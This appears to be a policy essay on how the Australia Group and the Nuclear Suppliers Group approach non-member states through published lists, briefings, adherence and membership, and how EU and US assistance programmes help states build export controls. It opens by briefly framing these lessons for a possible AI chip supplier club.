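# How export-control groups court and assist states outside them, and what this suggests for AI

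## Supplier groups and the states outside them

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common export controls without a treaty and apply them through national law. Its members, called participants, share a control list of goods, software and technology that need an export licence. States outside the group had no part in writing the list, but it affects what they buy from participants, and some of them make or ship the same goods. The groups and their participants therefore brief, train and sometimes enrol outsiders. If governments formed a similar group to coordinate controls on AI chips, computing services or models (an AI supplier club), it would also have to deal with states outside it, as the nuclear, chemical and biological groups have for decades.

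### The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Both groups began after governments found that ordinary trade had supplied a weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) came first, in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* traces the plutonium for that device to a Canadian-supplied reactor and American heavy water. Seven supplier states met in London in 1975, and a larger group of states published guidelines for nuclear exports in 1978. The NSG recounts this history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a paper it wrote and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated. The NSG now has 48 participating governments, including Russia and China.

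Part 1 of the NSG guidelines covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactor components. A state without nuclear weapons can buy them only if it accepts IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting) on all its nuclear activities, though India has been exempt from this condition since 2008. Part 2, added in 1992, covers dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. By then, Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods for its secret weapons programme and used them to build controlled equipment.

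The Australia Group does the same work for chemical and biological items. A UN team found in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries introduced controls, but these differed, and buyers looked for ways around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the controls, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. By 2025 the group had grown to 42 states and the European Union, with five control lists covering items from chemical precursors to plant pathogens (Brockmann, *The Australia Group at 40*, 2025). It is the only one of the four main regimes without Russia. The others are the NSG, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. A separate and older body, the Zangger Committee, interprets the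 export clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and houses its small secretariat. The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its records. Participants in both groups set the rules by consensus, so one government can block a change, but neither group votes on particular sales. Russia claimed exceptions to the NSG guidelines for fuel and equipment that it exported to India between the late 1990s and 2007, and in 2004 China claimed one to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other participants disputed the claims, Reitmann recounts, but the NSG has no mechanism for limiting supply.

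### One export licence

Suppose a manufacturer in Germany receives an order for a 6,000-litre glass-lined reactor, a steel tank with an enamel-like inner coat. The buyer is a trading company in a state outside the Australia Group, and the order names a local drug maker as the end user. Pharmaceutical and fine-chemical plants use such tanks because glass withstands corrosive mixtures, and a chemical weapons plant would want one for the same reason.

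The first check is against the control list. In the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), the first entry covers reactors of more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres in which every surface that touches the chemicals is glass, titanium, a high-nickel alloy or another listed material. The order fits this entry, but the entry has no legal force until legislators or ministries copy it into law. The UK Government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) puts a code letter under each entry that comes from a regime: A for the Australia Group, N and T for the two NSG lists. Copying takes time. A rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued in late December (BIS 2024) took up decisions from four Australia Group meetings, two of them held in 2023. According to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), NSG participants may act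 on each year's changes at once or wait for the consolidated text that the IAEA publishes every three years. Two participants can therefore work from different lists for a while.

The German authorities then decide on their own. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a participant refuses a transfer if it judges that someone intends the item for chemical or biological weapons, or if it sees a significant risk of diversion. An item is diverted when it goes to a user or use that the exporter's government did not authorise. Officials would ask whether a reactor of this size suits the drug maker's stated production, and whether the trading company can produce an authenticated certificate naming the final user. They would also check for earlier diversions and look at how well the recipient state, and any state on the route, controls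 its own exports. Before approving the sale, they should be satisfied that the reactor will stay at its destination, that the recipient government would control its re-export under the same guidelines, or that nobody will pass it on without German consent.

Governments rarely refuse export licences. According to figures that Reitmann cites, export controls covered 2 per cent of the European Union's exports in 2022, and governments denied 0.04 per cent. These figures exclude orders that exporters turned away without applying for a licence.

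Suppose the German authorities refuse because they cannot establish that the drug maker exists. They notify the other participants, since otherwise the trading company could "shop around", as Reitmann puts it, and try a manufacturer in Italy. The no-undercut rule then requires the Italian authorities to consult Germany before licensing an essentially identical export, for as long as the German denial stands. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. The NSG adopted a comparable procedure for dual-use items in 1992.

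Despite its name, the rule only requires states to consult. Italy can hear Germany's reasons and still approve the sale. The definition is also narrow. A new trading company at a new address counts as a new consignee, so the duty to consult then depends on somebody noticing the connection.

The buyer could instead order an 80-litre vessel, which falls below the list's threshold. Catch-all control addresses this by allowing authorities to require a licence for unlisted items. If the authorities tell the exporter that the vessel may be intended for chemical weapons activities, the exporter needs authorisation. If the exporter already knows of such a purpose, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The NSG added its own catch-all in 2004. The Australia Group's catch-all is weaker after a denial, because the group excludes catch-all denials from its no-undercut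 rule and only encourages participants to share information about them. Italy could therefore allow the export of the 80-litre vessel without consulting Germany.

All of this depends on governments telling each other which exports they have refused and why. Reitmann reports that NSG participants now share less information, as relations between several of them have soured, and that authorities may apply the guidelines less consistently as a result.

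### Why the groups approach outsiders

One reason is that companies outside the group can also make the controlled goods. The United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), a guide for customs and licensing officers, lists ten countries with companies that can make the controlled types of chemical reactor. All except China take part in the Australia Group. If Germany refuses a licence, the trading company can turn to a Chinese manufacturer, which needs only whatever licence Chinese law requires. The no-undercut rule does not oblige China to consult Germany. Tucker (2008) observes in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors* that states seeking chemical weapons typically rely on imported precursors. This reliance gives suppliers leverage, and each capable supplier outside the controls reduces that leverage.

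Goods can also be diverted in transit. The German authorities might approve a sale to a plausible buyer in a port state, where a freight agent reloads the reactor for somewhere else. Passing goods through an intermediate country on the way to their destination is called transhipment. If the port state has no law on it, its customs officers may have no grounds to hold the crate. But some of the world's largest shipping hubs belong to none of the regimes and, according to Reitmann, have become role models in applying export controls. Preventing diversion depends on the law and the people enforcing it, and a state can have both without joining a regime.

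The other reason is resentment. The NSG acknowledges in the IAEA paper that outsiders suspect it of trying to deprive them of nuclear technology and of imposing requirements "which have been made without their participation". The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) require the end user to state where and how it will use the item and to promise that the item will not go into a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel cycle. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure a right of consent over any resale to a third country. The NSG answers that most of its own participants are large importers of nuclear items and give the same assurances under Part 1. That is true, but importers that participate also have a say in the terms. Developing states have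 taken the wider complaint about access to technology to the UN General Assembly.

The two problems are connected. A supplier regime has no officers of its own, and only the port state's customs service can open a crate in its port. A government that thinks the rules are illegitimate has less reason to spend money enforcing them.

This gives two separate tests for anything the groups or their participants offer outsiders. The first is whether it reduces diversion, so that fewer controlled items reach users whom no exporting government approved. The second is whether it reduces resentment, so that the states bound by the rules object to them less. New laws and trained officials are a means of reducing diversion, but they are weak evidence that diversion has fallen and no evidence that resentment has.

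### Four things that go by the name of outreach

Officials and analysts use "outreach" loosely. Reitmann counts help with building export-control systems as part of the NSG Chair's outreach, and the NSG's own description does not separate briefings and advice from recruiting states to follow its guidelines. The term covers at least four activities, and we can't expect them all to solve the same problem.

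Information is the simplest of these. Outreach in the strict sense means the briefings, visits and dialogues through which a regime explains its rules and encourages outsiders to adopt them. The information can be quite practical. A customs officer can learn from the United States Government handbook that a reactor's glass lining is often blue or white and that the nameplate should give the manufacturer and model. Both groups meet in private, and briefings could plausibly ease the resentment this secrecy causes. They cannot do much about exclusion, because outsiders are briefed after the decision is made. They also do little to prevent diversion where the officer who recognises the reactor has no legal power to stop it.

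Control assistance, which is help in writing, administering and enforcing export-control law, supplies that power. The European Union's Partner-to-Partner programme is a leading example. Of the four, control assistance is aimed most directly at diversion. It could either ease or deepen resentment, because the receiving state gains a working licensing office, but that office's job is to enforce a list that other states wrote.

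Full membership could in principle help with both problems, because participants share in decisions and exchange information about the exports they have denied. But few of the states with complaints can get it. The Australia Group's criteria, as summarized on the World Trade Organization (WTO) website, include being a manufacturer, exporter or transhipper of controlled items, and every existing participant has to agree to admit a new one. A country that only buys reactors, and objects to the terms of purchase, does not obviously qualify. It can become an adherent, a state that formally declares it will follow the guidelines and lists but has no vote on them. This may tighten its controls, but it does not resolve the complaint about exclusion.

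Capability transfer is the supply of equipment, access or skills that let a state use the controlled technology itself. Teaching an officer to recognise a glass-lined reactor, by contrast, does not help the state make medicine in one. In the nuclear field, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training and equipment for work such as health care and agriculture, and the 25 cooperation agreements the United States has with 49 countries, the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community. Only this fourth activity addresses the complaint about access. Its effect on diversion is uncertain. A supplier can attach inspections and consent rights to what it provides, and so learn more about the recipient's programme than it would by refusing. But the recipient also gains equipment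 it could misuse, as India did with the Canadian reactor and American heavy water it received for peaceful purposes.

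## How the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group approach non-members

A state outside these groups can deal with them at five levels. It can read what they publish, meet their representatives, copy their control lists into its own law, declare adherence, or apply to join. It can stop at any level, and some states have skipped a level.

| Level | What the state gives | What it receives | Who decides |
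|---|---|---|---|
| Published lists and guidance | Nothing | Lists, guidelines and some practical advice | Participants choose what to publish |
| Briefings, visits and dialogues | Officials' time | Explanations of list changes, answers to questions | The chair and participants choose whom to approach |
| Adoption in national law | Legislation, licensing staff, regular updates | A ready-made technical standard | The state alone |
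| Declared adherence | A formal political commitment | Closer contact with the chair, more information | The state alone |
| Membership | A complete control system, its own denial notices, confidentiality | A say in decisions, other participants' denials and risk assessments | All participants, by consensus |

A state can adopt most of the groups' obligations on its own, but it gets a say in them only if every participant agrees.

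### Published lists and guidance

Any government can download both groups' guidelines and control lists and use them without telling anyone. The NSG also explains each change, so a licensing officer outside the group can see both what was revised and why. At the 2025 plenary, for example, participants revised the entry for turboexpanders, machines that chill a gas by letting it expand. In its slides, the NSG explains that the new temperature range reflects how the machines actually run.

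The NSG also publishes good-practice documents on subjects such as transhipment, compliance inside companies and the transfer of technical knowledge. The Australia Group's main aid is the American handbook on its control lists, and it publishes no guidance on specific problems of implementation. This gap matters because, as Brockmann reports, officials in training programmes regularly tell donors that such documents help them adopt the rules. The Australia Group does publish the factors it weighs when it considers adding an item to a list, which outsiders can use to anticipate changes and comment on them.

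The Australia Group reports publicly on its meetings more consistently than the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) does. The Australia Group's chair issues a public statement after every annual plenary. The NSG's statement needs consensus, and Maletta and colleagues note that its participants have failed to agree on one several times since 2022. Some NSG chairs have made up for this by posting notes on the chair's page of the NSG website.

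The NSG explains itself in a standard paper, and the IAEA circulated a new version in May 2026. Reitmann (2023), writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, criticised an earlier version as twelve pages of clunky prose that buried the NSG's answers to common criticisms and gave other countries little of what they needed to know. Tropepi (2026) described the 2026 revision as a factual update in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, which he delivered for the NSG's chair at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

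### Briefings, visits and dialogues

The Australia Group claims to engage with around 50 non-participants a year, a figure Brockmann traces to a presentation in Tokyo in January 2014. The figure includes briefings on list changes that Australian diplomats deliver abroad, so some of the 50 may have received little more than an updated list and an offer to answer questions.

Visits require more work from both sides. Between 2012 and 2016 the Australia Group held bilateral meetings with countries including China, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. Several have large chemical industries or busy ports, which fits the aim of reaching other suppliers and transhipment states.

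The group then turned to regional meetings called Australia Group Dialogues, with Latin American states in Buenos Aires in 2017, African states in London in 2018 and Middle Eastern states in Malta in 2019. The chair explained the group's work and recent list changes, and visiting officials could ask questions. When large meetings resumed after the pandemic, the group replaced the dialogues with outreach sessions attached to its own working meetings, in Rome in 2023 and Berlin in 2024. The dialogues had been open to a wide range of states from a region, whereas the group invites selected, interested states to the sessions. The sessions may suit governments close to declaring adherence, but sceptical governments are less likely to attend.

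The plenary now also has an outreach session. Singapore took part in 2025, and the discussion covered both how states run their own controls and what the group wants from them. According to the Australia Group (2025), India and South Korea described their practices at the same session. Non-members may find these accounts more persuasive than a briefing from the chair, particularly India's, since India was itself a non-member until 2018.

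The Australia Group (2026) reports that at the June 2026 plenary the chair and participants "agreed to increase individual and joint outreach". The 2025 plenary had agreed to the same thing in almost the same words, and neither statement gives a target, a budget or a list of countries. Brockmann observes that much of the text in these statements repeats from year to year. The decision is therefore weak evidence that outreach will grow. The activities of individual participants are somewhat better evidence. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) says that Japan presented its regional non-proliferation talks in Asia and its outreach in the Philippines at the 2026 plenary.

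The NSG's chair and the heads of its working bodies visit applicants, suppliers outside the group and other interested states each year. They also speak at outside events such as the Asian Export Control Seminar. The NSG held occasional collective outreach meetings until 2014, and a licensing official said publicly in July 2024 that the group was working to revive them. The revival has produced at least one event. Tropepi told the NPT conference that the NSG had held a seminar during its 2025 plenary week for African states using or considering its guidelines. His account covers the plenaries up to 2025, and Argentina has since taken over the chair from South Africa.

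The two groups choose their chairs differently, which probably affects their outreach. As permanent chair of the Australia Group, Australia can use its embassies to keep up a relationship with a foreign ministry for years, but nearly all the work falls on one government. The NSG chair has passed from Argentina to Brazil, then South Africa, then back to Argentina since 2022. Brockmann notes that regimes with rotating chairs have often limited themselves to initiatives that fit into one year, which is a short time to persuade a government to write a new law.

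### Adopting the lists in national law

A government can adopt the groups' lists without their approval, but it has to pass legislation, staff a licensing office and update its own list whenever the groups revise theirs. It pays for this itself or with help from donor programmes. In return, it gets a technical standard it did not have to develop and a way to comply with UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which obliges every state to maintain export controls.

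Many states outside the Australia Group use its control lists. According to Brockmann, most of the states that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of them. Some consult the lists while drafting their own, and others copy the European Union's dual-use list, which combines the lists of all four main regimes. A state that copies the EU list applies the Australia Group's rules even if it has never had contact with the group.

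The best available count for nuclear items comes from the NSG chair in 2015, and Maletta and colleagues repeat it. The chair reported that 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists. If that figure includes the NSG's own participants, of which there are now 48, only about 30 were outsiders. The chair also reported that 15 of the NSG's outreach partners, all outside the group, had gone further and fully harmonised their systems with its guidelines as well as its lists. Both figures are more than ten years old and count states by the rules they have adopted, so they may include states that have never stopped a shipment.

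### Declaring adherence

An adherent makes a public promise in addition to its national law. The Australia Group introduced a formal procedure for this in 2014, in which a government notifies the chair that it will follow the guidelines and control lists. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains that participants do not vote on whether to accept this declaration. They also do not verify it, so adherence is easy to declare. But a licensing officer in Germany learns only what the other government intends, and would still have to judge how well that government enforces its rules.

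Kazakhstan declared adherence in 2015, and no other country did so for ten years. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere but had not sent the notification by mid-2025. Albania adhered on 20 May 2025, and Montenegro had done so by the end of the year. The Australia Group called 2025 "a historic year" because of these two declarations. Both countries are candidates for EU membership, and every EU member state participates in the group, so they may have had reasons to align that had little to do with its outreach.

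The new adherents are also not the states whose commitment would do most to prevent diversion. The Australia Group (2024) said it wanted its rules adopted in "key transport and transhipment hubs". Singapore is such a hub, and Brockmann lists it with the Philippines among states that already have advanced controls and use the group's lists. He considers both well placed to adhere or even apply for membership, but neither has declared adherence.

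In exchange for its promise, an adherent receives what the group calls "a broad range of information" from the chair and participants. For example, the group regularly invited Kazakhstan to dialogues, briefed it on list changes, kept it in contact with the chair and offered help with implementation. Much of this is available to other states too. Non-participants attend dialogues and receive briefings, and the 2026 plenary repeated a standing offer to help any state carry out its duties under the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

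Information about refused exports is more valuable, but participants keep it strictly confidential. In the previous section's example, Germany refused the export of a glass-lined reactor, and the trading company might next approach a supplier in Kazakhstan. The published benefits would not entitle Kazakh officials to know about the German refusal, though a participant could choose to tell them.

A government becomes an NSG adherent by writing to the Director General of the IAEA, who publishes the letter as a circular. Maletta and colleagues count six adherents, which are India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, are outside the NPT and have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not acknowledge its own. An adherent's promise covers its own exports and does not settle what NSG participants may sell to it.

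Reitmann's 2023 commentary argues that the NSG should focus on adherence and admit few new participants. His first reason is that each additional participant makes consensus harder to reach, and tension between existing participants has already made it difficult to amend the guidelines. His second is that most states outside the NSG are small, export no nuclear goods and have no interest in joining. Their ports still matter because smugglers can ship goods through them. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan reportedly used more than 30 shipping points to move nuclear goods to Libya and North Korea.

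The argument is persuasive about diversion but doesn't address the complaint about exclusion. The NSG had also done little to make adherence easy when Reitmann wrote. It published no complete list of adherents, and a search of the IAEA's online archive returned only some of the letters. A government that wanted to ask an adherent about its experience first had to work out which states had adhered. Reitmann proposed a public list, a template for the letter and a plain account of the laws an adherent would need.

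### Applying for membership

The Australia Group's *Membership* page describes a two-stage application process. The interested government first sends the chair a diplomatic note, and participants decide whether they are willing to consider an application. If they are, the government then submits a full account of its laws and policy. This saves officials from preparing a long application that has no chance of success, but it also lets participants turn a state away before examining its controls.

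Participants then check the file against a list of criteria and may question the applicant directly. The applicant must:

- belong, in good standing, to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons;
- make, export or tranship items on the control lists;
- follow the group's guidelines and control every item on its lists, with working licensing and enforcement;
- have legal penalties for violations and be willing to use them;
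- set up channels for exchanging information, including notices of denied exports, and keep what it learns confidential;
- agree to take part in a way that makes the group more effective.

The group grants no exemptions. It states that its criteria "include, but are not limited to" these, so meeting them all does not entitle a state to join. The last criterion leaves room for political judgement, and a single participant can block admission.

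A successful applicant gains much more than an adherent does. It can block changes to the rules, and it receives the other participants' denial notices. Its officials join closed meetings where participants compare assessments of particular countries and of attempts to buy controlled goods illegally. Customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers separately share how they detected and prosecuted violations.

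Few states have gained this access recently. The Australia Group grew from 15 states in 1985 to 30 by 1996, and most of its other current members had joined by 2007. Since then it has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018. Over the same years, Resolution 1540 and the donor programmes greatly increased the number of states with export controls. There are probably more qualified outsiders now than twenty years ago, but the public record does not show how many of them applied.

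### India's applications

India sought entry to all four main export-control regimes and got into three. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018, according to WorldECR (2018), a trade journal on export controls. It failed to win consensus in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2016 and is still not a member.

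The two groups look for membership of different treaties. The Australia Group asks for membership of the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and India belongs to both. The corresponding treaty for the NSG is the NPT, which recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a device before 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy organisation, says that the NSG has turned down India and Pakistan because they are not parties to the NPT. Neither country could remove that obstacle by improving its export controls.

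The Center also reports that India says it applied to gain access to raw nuclear materials for its civil power programme. But the NSG's 2008 exemption already lets participants sell to India without inspections of all its nuclear activities. Membership would add a voice in the rules and, because the group decides by consensus, a veto over later applicants. Whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could therefore keep the other out. Pakistan already objects that the NSG gives India special treatment. Admitting India alone would add to that grievance, and India could make it permanent by blocking Pakistan's entry.

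It is hard to say how much outreach contributed to India's admission to the Australia Group. The group met Indian officials in 2014, four years before India joined. However, India entered three regimes within twenty months, which suggests a broad diplomatic effort by India and its supporters. India also joined without first declaring adherence to the group's rules, while Kazakhstan, which had declared adherence, had still not become a member in 2026.

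### Why so few states adhere

By 2026 the Australia Group had three adherents, more than a decade after it created the procedure for becoming one. Brockmann offers several explanations, based partly on conversations he and his colleagues had with officials during training projects.

One is status, because some governments see adherence as second-class membership, or fear appearing to have settled for less than they deserve. Declaring adherence also limits a government's options in later political disputes about export controls.

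The benefits of adhering to the Australia Group are also vague. The group's website does not list them, and because it had only one adherent for ten years, the group could arrange everything case by case. A finance ministry that asked what the country would get for its promise would find little in writing. Some governments also believe that they already do enough by controlling the chemicals and pathogens covered by the two weapons conventions, and see no advantage in controlling reactors and fermenters as well.

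Adherence does not lead to membership either. The Australia Group has made clear that no adherent automatically becomes a participant, whatever conditions it meets. India and Pakistan are both NSG adherents but have failed to gain membership.

A state like Singapore may see little to gain from declaring adherence. It already applies the lists, so it already has whatever commercial reputation comes with them. A declaration would add a political commitment and some extra briefings. This is an inference from what adherents receive, and Singapore may have other reasons for holding back.

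Brockmann recommends that the Australia Group explain and expand the benefits of adherence, for instance by giving adherents all its existing guidance documents. He goes further than Reitmann on membership by proposing that the group eventually invite emerging economies with large biotechnology sectors and mature controls to begin the process of joining. This would do more to address exclusion, but it would also enlarge a group that still has to decide by consensus.

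Reitmann's 2023 proposals for the NSG include an easier way to give outsiders some influence. If the group announced its meeting dates in advance and published its plenary agenda, adherents could send comments to sympathetic participants while a proposal was still open, though they would still have no vote. He expected China and Russia to resist, but pointed out that groups of willing states could adopt several of his measures without consensus.

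### The reply that published lists are a public good

Both groups respond to complaints about exclusion by pointing to what they provide for free. The Australia Group (2025) calls its work "a vital global good" in its anniversary statement, and the NSG's 2026 slides use a similar phrase for its guidelines and lists. Anyone can use the lists for free, and one state's use doesn't limit another's.

Maletta and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this for the nuclear field. Somebody has to follow developments in reactors, centrifuges and machine tools, decide which specifications matter, and rewrite the list every year. That work would strain even the best-equipped national authority working alone, and a small licensing office probably could not do it at all. NSG participants share the work and publish the result. If the UN took it over, it would presumably also decide by consensus, but more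 slowly because many more governments would have to agree. Without consensus, states that had been outvoted on a voluntary rule could ignore it.

They also make an economic argument. Officials in states that recently set up controls say that trade in high-technology goods increased afterwards, and Maletta and colleagues cite recent studies of trade data that support them. Controls could plausibly increase trade, because exporters and their governments worry less about diversion when the buyer's country has working controls. The causation could also run the other way, since a country that expects to import more advanced equipment has a reason to introduce controls first.

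The argument about shared work is a good defence of having one expert list, but it does not show that the present participants should write it. A state can use the list for free and still object that the same list determines which of its purchases need a foreign government's permission.

Publishing guidance freely also weakens the case for adherence, because it leaves the groups with less to offer a state in return for a formal promise. They can still offer mostly confidential information, such as denial notices, but participants would have to trust an adherent a good deal before sharing it.

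Some participants doubt that good lists are enough to win outsiders over. South Africa hosted the NSG's 2025 plenary, and its foreign minister warned in the opening speech against unwarranted restrictions on developing countries. In that speech, *Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary meeting*, Lamola (2025) said that states outside the group would be more willing to use its guidelines voluntarily if suppliers did not interfere with their right to peaceful nuclear technology. He offered no evidence, but he was speaking for the host country, which is a member of the group.

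## How the EU and the United States help states build export controls

A government that copies a control list into its law still needs people who can apply it. They have to recognise that a glass-lined reactor is on the list, decide whether its buyer is genuine, and find the shipment if the exporter never applied for a licence. The European Union and the United States both pay for training in this work and help governments draft export-control laws. The EU does so through its Partner-to-Partner programme for dual-use goods (P2P), and the United States through its Export Control and Related Border Security programme (EXBS). A state that takes their help, called a partner country, does not have to join or adhere to any supplier regime.

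### The size of the EU programme

P2P started in 2004 with four partners in South East Europe. The European Union says that the programme now works with more than 30 countries in 12 regions, and that more than 17 countries have formally adopted some version of the EU's dual-use control list. Other EU-funded sources give higher counts, probably because they include countries with only recent or occasional contact. *Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items* (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024), a manual funded by P2P, gives a figure of more than 50 long-term partnerships since 2004. The EU Global Threats programme, which now includes P2P, lists 51 locations for the current worldwide project alone, including India and South Africa, which already take part in supplier regimes.

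The budgets are modest. The figures for the first four projects in the table come from the European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018), an audit of the larger programme that included these projects.

| Project | Regions | Dates | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Central Asia, Middle East | December 2013 to July 2019 | €3.5 million |
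| 43 | South East and Eastern Europe, Middle East, Gulf, North Africa and Sahel, Central Asia | September 2015 to June 2017 | €2.2 million |
| 47 | South-East Asia | September 2015 to August 2018 | €3.5 million |
| 64 | North Africa and Sahel, South East and Eastern Europe | 2017 programme | €3.0 million |
| Current worldwide project | 51 locations | December 2023 to December 2026 | €6.0 million |

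Divided evenly, the current project's money comes to about €38,000 a year for each location. That could pay for some workshops and expert visits, but the partner government has to fund its own licensing office. Some regions also have their own projects, such as the EU Global Threats programme's *Project 089*, which covers the Gulf states, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon.

The EU relies on national agencies and universities to do the work. Expertise France, the French agency for technical cooperation, runs projects alongside the French and German licensing offices, the universities of Liège and Barcelona, and King's College London, with contributions from about 200 experts. Because licensing offices take part, many of the trainers do the same job at home. The German office, BAFA, coordinates the Gulf and Middle East project and issues Germany's export licences, so it would handle an order like the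 one for the glass-lined reactor.

### Choosing a partner and agreeing a roadmap

Caponetti, in *Looking for the correlation between EU international trade policy*, describes how the EU chooses partner countries. The EU considers how much a country matters to its security and foreign policy, how much the two trade, and whether the country makes, imports or tranships dual-use goods. It favours countries that already receive other EU assistance, because the projects can complement each other. A partner's government must also be willing to cooperate.

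Caponetti works at the University of Liège, one of the bodies that run P2P, but she criticises the programme's outreach, arguing that it ends up serving the EU's trade policy. When she wrote, P2P had 32 partner countries, and 18 of them had signed trade agreements with the EU. China, India, Pakistan and the nine South-East Asian partners had none, but the EU was negotiating with most of them. She infers that the EU now tends to bring a country into the programme before opening trade talks with it, "to prepare the playfield before the game".

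The order of events is suggestive, but it does not show which policy serves the other. The EU selects partner countries partly because they are important trading partners, so it would probably negotiate trade agreements with many of them anyway. Caponetti's worry about credibility is harder to dismiss, because a government that suspects a commercial motive may treat export controls as a condition of market access and do only as much as the trade deal requires.

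Once a country agrees to take part, its officials and the EU's experts draw up a roadmap of shared objectives and the activities meant to reach them. They revise it during later visits. Michel and colleagues organise the planning around four questions: why the country needs controls, what goods and activities they should cover, who will write and enforce them, and how officials will decide on applications. In many countries the EU can start from an existing network, because its separate programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has already brought the relevant ministries together.

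The roadmap gives partner countries a say in what happens under a project, but they have had less say in which projects are set up. Of the four earlier projects in the table, only the South-East Asian one began as a proposal from the region, and the European Commission proposed the other three.

Governments also need a reason to spend their own money. According to Expertise France's *European Union “Partner-to-Partner” Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods*, a country's appeal to foreign investors depends directly on whether it has effective trade controls. Whether or not trade grows, this argument gives a trade ministry a reason to care about a security programme.

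Assistance does not guarantee membership of the regimes, even with EU backing. The Commission supported Serbia's accession to all of them, though Serbia had not formally applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Serbia joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2013. When Michel and colleagues published their manual, Serbia's application to the Wassenaar Arrangement had been pending since 2009, and it had heard nothing further from the Australia Group since answering the group's questionnaire in 2018.

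### From a law to a prosecution

The work usually starts with legal experts helping officials draft or amend legislation so that it covers the right goods and activities and gives somebody the power to refuse a licence. With EU support, Serbia and Montenegro, then a single state, passed a law in 2005 on trade in arms and dual-use goods. It moved licensing from the defence ministry to a civilian one. This mattered because the defence ministry had been licensing exports by state-owned arms factories that were under its own patronage. But the law did not cover technical assistance or brokering, so a Serbian dealer could still arrange a sale between two foreign companies without a licence.

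The law also needs a control list, and partner countries often start from the EU's. Caponetti compared the results in Jordan and Kazakhstan and found that the main achievement in both was a translation of the EU regulation and list, into Arabic and Russian respectively. She argues this was more useful than it sounds, because both governments could then update their national lists. Kazakhstan also set up an identification centre for controlled goods. The results were similar even though Kazakhstan's trade agreement with the EU included a promise to build export controls and Jordan's did not. This suggests that such clauses do little by themselves, although a comparison of only two countries is weak evidence.

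A control list goes out of date unless someone maintains it. When Serbia brought in new laws in 2014, its officials were still using EU lists from 2009. Customs officers also have to work with the tariff codes under which traders declare goods, and these do not match the entries on a control list. Jordan was therefore preparing a correlation list, which shows which tariff codes may contain controlled items.

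Licensing officers need application forms, deadlines, grounds for refusal and a way to consult other ministries. P2P trains them with case studies and table-top exercises, in which officials discuss an imaginary case and decide how to handle it. The EU's common training toolkit runs from online introductions to specialised courses. The EU also trains local instructors so that the teaching can continue after the European experts leave.

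Customs officers then have to find goods that exporters mislabel or do not declare, and investigators and prosecutors have to build a case after a seizure. Whether this work is worth the effort depends on the penalties. Morocco's law sets fines of 500,000 to 5 million dirhams for exporting dual-use goods without a licence, or with one obtained through false documents, and allows the authorities to seize the goods.

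The remaining work is with exporters, whom the government may first have to identify. Thailand has identified its traders in dual-use goods, which the EU Global Threats programme lists among P2P's achievements. Officials can then encourage companies to adopt internal compliance programmes, which are procedures for screening customers, keeping records and checking shipments. Morocco chose not to make these compulsory at first, because companies differ in the staff and money they can spare.

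### The Philippines, from bill to licence

The Philippines began working on a strategic trade law in 2005, passed it in 2015 and started licensing exports in 2020. Janice Sacedon-Dimayacyac, who directed the country's Strategic Trade Management Office, describes the process in a chapter of a manual by Michel and colleagues. She is well informed, but she is writing about her own office, and the EU paid for the manual.

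Legislators filed bills in three successive Congresses, in 2009, 2010 and 2013. The second attempt reached an impasse, and the president's legislative liaison office then consulted the ministries to produce a version they could all accept. The need for a law became more urgent in 2012, when the authorities arrested two men in the Philippines, Parviz Khaki and Daniel Frosch. Sacedon-Dimayacyac describes them as part of a network supplying nuclear-related goods to a country under UN sanctions. The liaison office finished the consensus bill in January 2015, and it became law that November.

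Sacedon-Dimayacyac credits P2P, the American EXBS programme and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry with helping to start and support the legislative process, but does not say what each contributed.

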